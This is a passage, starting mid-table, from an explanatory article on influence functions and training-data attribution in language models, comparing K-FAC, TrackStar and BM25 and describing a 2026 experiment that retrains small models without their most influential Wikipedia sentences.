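| Reflexives | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 | 100 |
| Polarity items | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 | Below K-FAC |
| Quantifiers | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 | Below K-FAC |
| Questions | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 | About the same as K-FAC |

K-FAC did best of the three influence methods on all four patterns. TrackStar did best on facts, reaching 35% on Common Corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. Both percentages are far above chance, since the sentences removed for all the facts together made up only about 1% of each corpus.

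Some of the apparent misses may be errors in the filters. On a hand-checked sample of 100 sentences, the filter for questions found only 62% of the true cases, and 62% of the sentences it selected were true cases. Other misses were sentences that were related to the pattern but did not contain it. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn to write "The boy hurt himself". For facts, the scoring also added some noise, because scaling every gradient to the same length gave more weight to very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

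### Comparing influence scores with word matching

BM25 gets a perfect result on reflexives because the two sentences in a pair differ only in a word such as "himself", so subtracting one score from the other leaves a search for that word. The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves only the names of the countries, so a sentence about France scores about as well as one about Paris and France. BM25 improved substantially when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement alone. Its lower score on facts is therefore weak evidence that influence methods find facts better than a word search does.

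Earlier comparisons that Sindlinger and colleagues cite favoured BM25. Akyürek and colleagues found in 2022 that it was better than TracIn at tracing facts they had taught a model by fine-tuning. In 2025, Chang and colleagues found that BM25 was better than their own method, TrackStar, at retrieving texts that state a fact. A word search like BM25 is probably a good way to start looking for documents that state a fact, and it also takes far less computation.

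However, removing a sentence that states a fact would change little if the model had already learned that fact elsewhere. Finding out which sentences matter requires removing them and retraining the model.

### Removing the most influential sentences

*Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, from October 2026, describes such an experiment. The researchers trained five language models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they ranked every sentence by its estimated influence on the model's preference for correct sentences. They set aside the sentences that contained the pattern, to find out what else helps a model learn it, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained from scratch, with the same initial parameters and data order.

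For comparison, they retrained other models, some without 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and similar word frequencies, and others without the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest. They tested every model on sentence pairs not used in the selection. The table shows accuracy on some of the patterns, averaged over the five models.

| Pattern | Full corpus | Random sentences removed | BM25's choice removed | Most influential removed |
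|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agrees with a plural subject | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 89.9 |
| "This" or "these" agrees with its noun | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| "Him" or "himself" in a subordinate clause | 77.4 | 77.9 | 77.3 | 61.7 |
| "More than" or "at least" after "no" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 40.1 |
| "Ever" after "only" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 |
| "It's herself who…" | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 |

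Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for every pattern in all five models. The average extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for one pattern typically lowered accuracy on that pattern by 11.4 points and on any other by 0.3. This is strong evidence that influence scores can identify a group of sentences that matters for a particular behaviour, even though the formula assumes a tiny change and the test involved retraining from scratch.

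For each of the five patterns that appeared in at least 60,000 sentences, the researchers removed a random 60,000 of those sentences. Accuracy fell less each time than when they removed the influential sentences without the pattern. For "more than" and "at least", it fell to 71.3% instead of 40.1%. The comparison is uneven because one set was a random sample and the other was the top of a ranking. The random sample also contained only 13% to 87% of the sentences with the pattern, and the rest could still teach the model the pattern, like the second copy in the example with two copies.

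The ranking did favour sentences with the pattern. For quantifiers after "there", such sentences made up 90% of the top 100, 15% of the top 60,000 and 1.2% of the corpus. Sindlinger and colleagues also found the highest share for this pattern. This suggests that a top-ten list can sometimes be a good guide to direct evidence while missing most of the sentences that matter.

The very low accuracies require some caution. A model that had lost a pattern and had no other bias would score about 50%, but without the influential sentences, the models chose the correct version of "It's herself who…" only 6.3% of the time. Removing those sentences may have left others that favour the wrong version, or changed the models' preferences for particular words in the test sentences. The researchers acknowledge that, for patterns the models had not learned well, removal may only have shifted preferences tied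 to the test's sentence templates.

The experiment also tested the ranking only on large groups of sentences. It does not show that a sentence's score predicts the effect of removing it, or that the sum of 60,000 scores predicts the size of the drop. For two patterns, the researchers also removed only the top 20,000 sentences, which caused about 60% of the extra loss from removing 60,000. Higher-ranked sentences may therefore matter more, but the same result could arise if each further removal did less damage regardless of rank.

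Training these 275 models took about 5,700 GPU-hours, so repeating the test on a much larger model would take a great deal of computing time. The method could also overlook important groups of sentences, because it selects them by their individual scores. If a model learns the same thing from thousands of sentences, each may have a score close to zero, and none would reach the top of the ranking.
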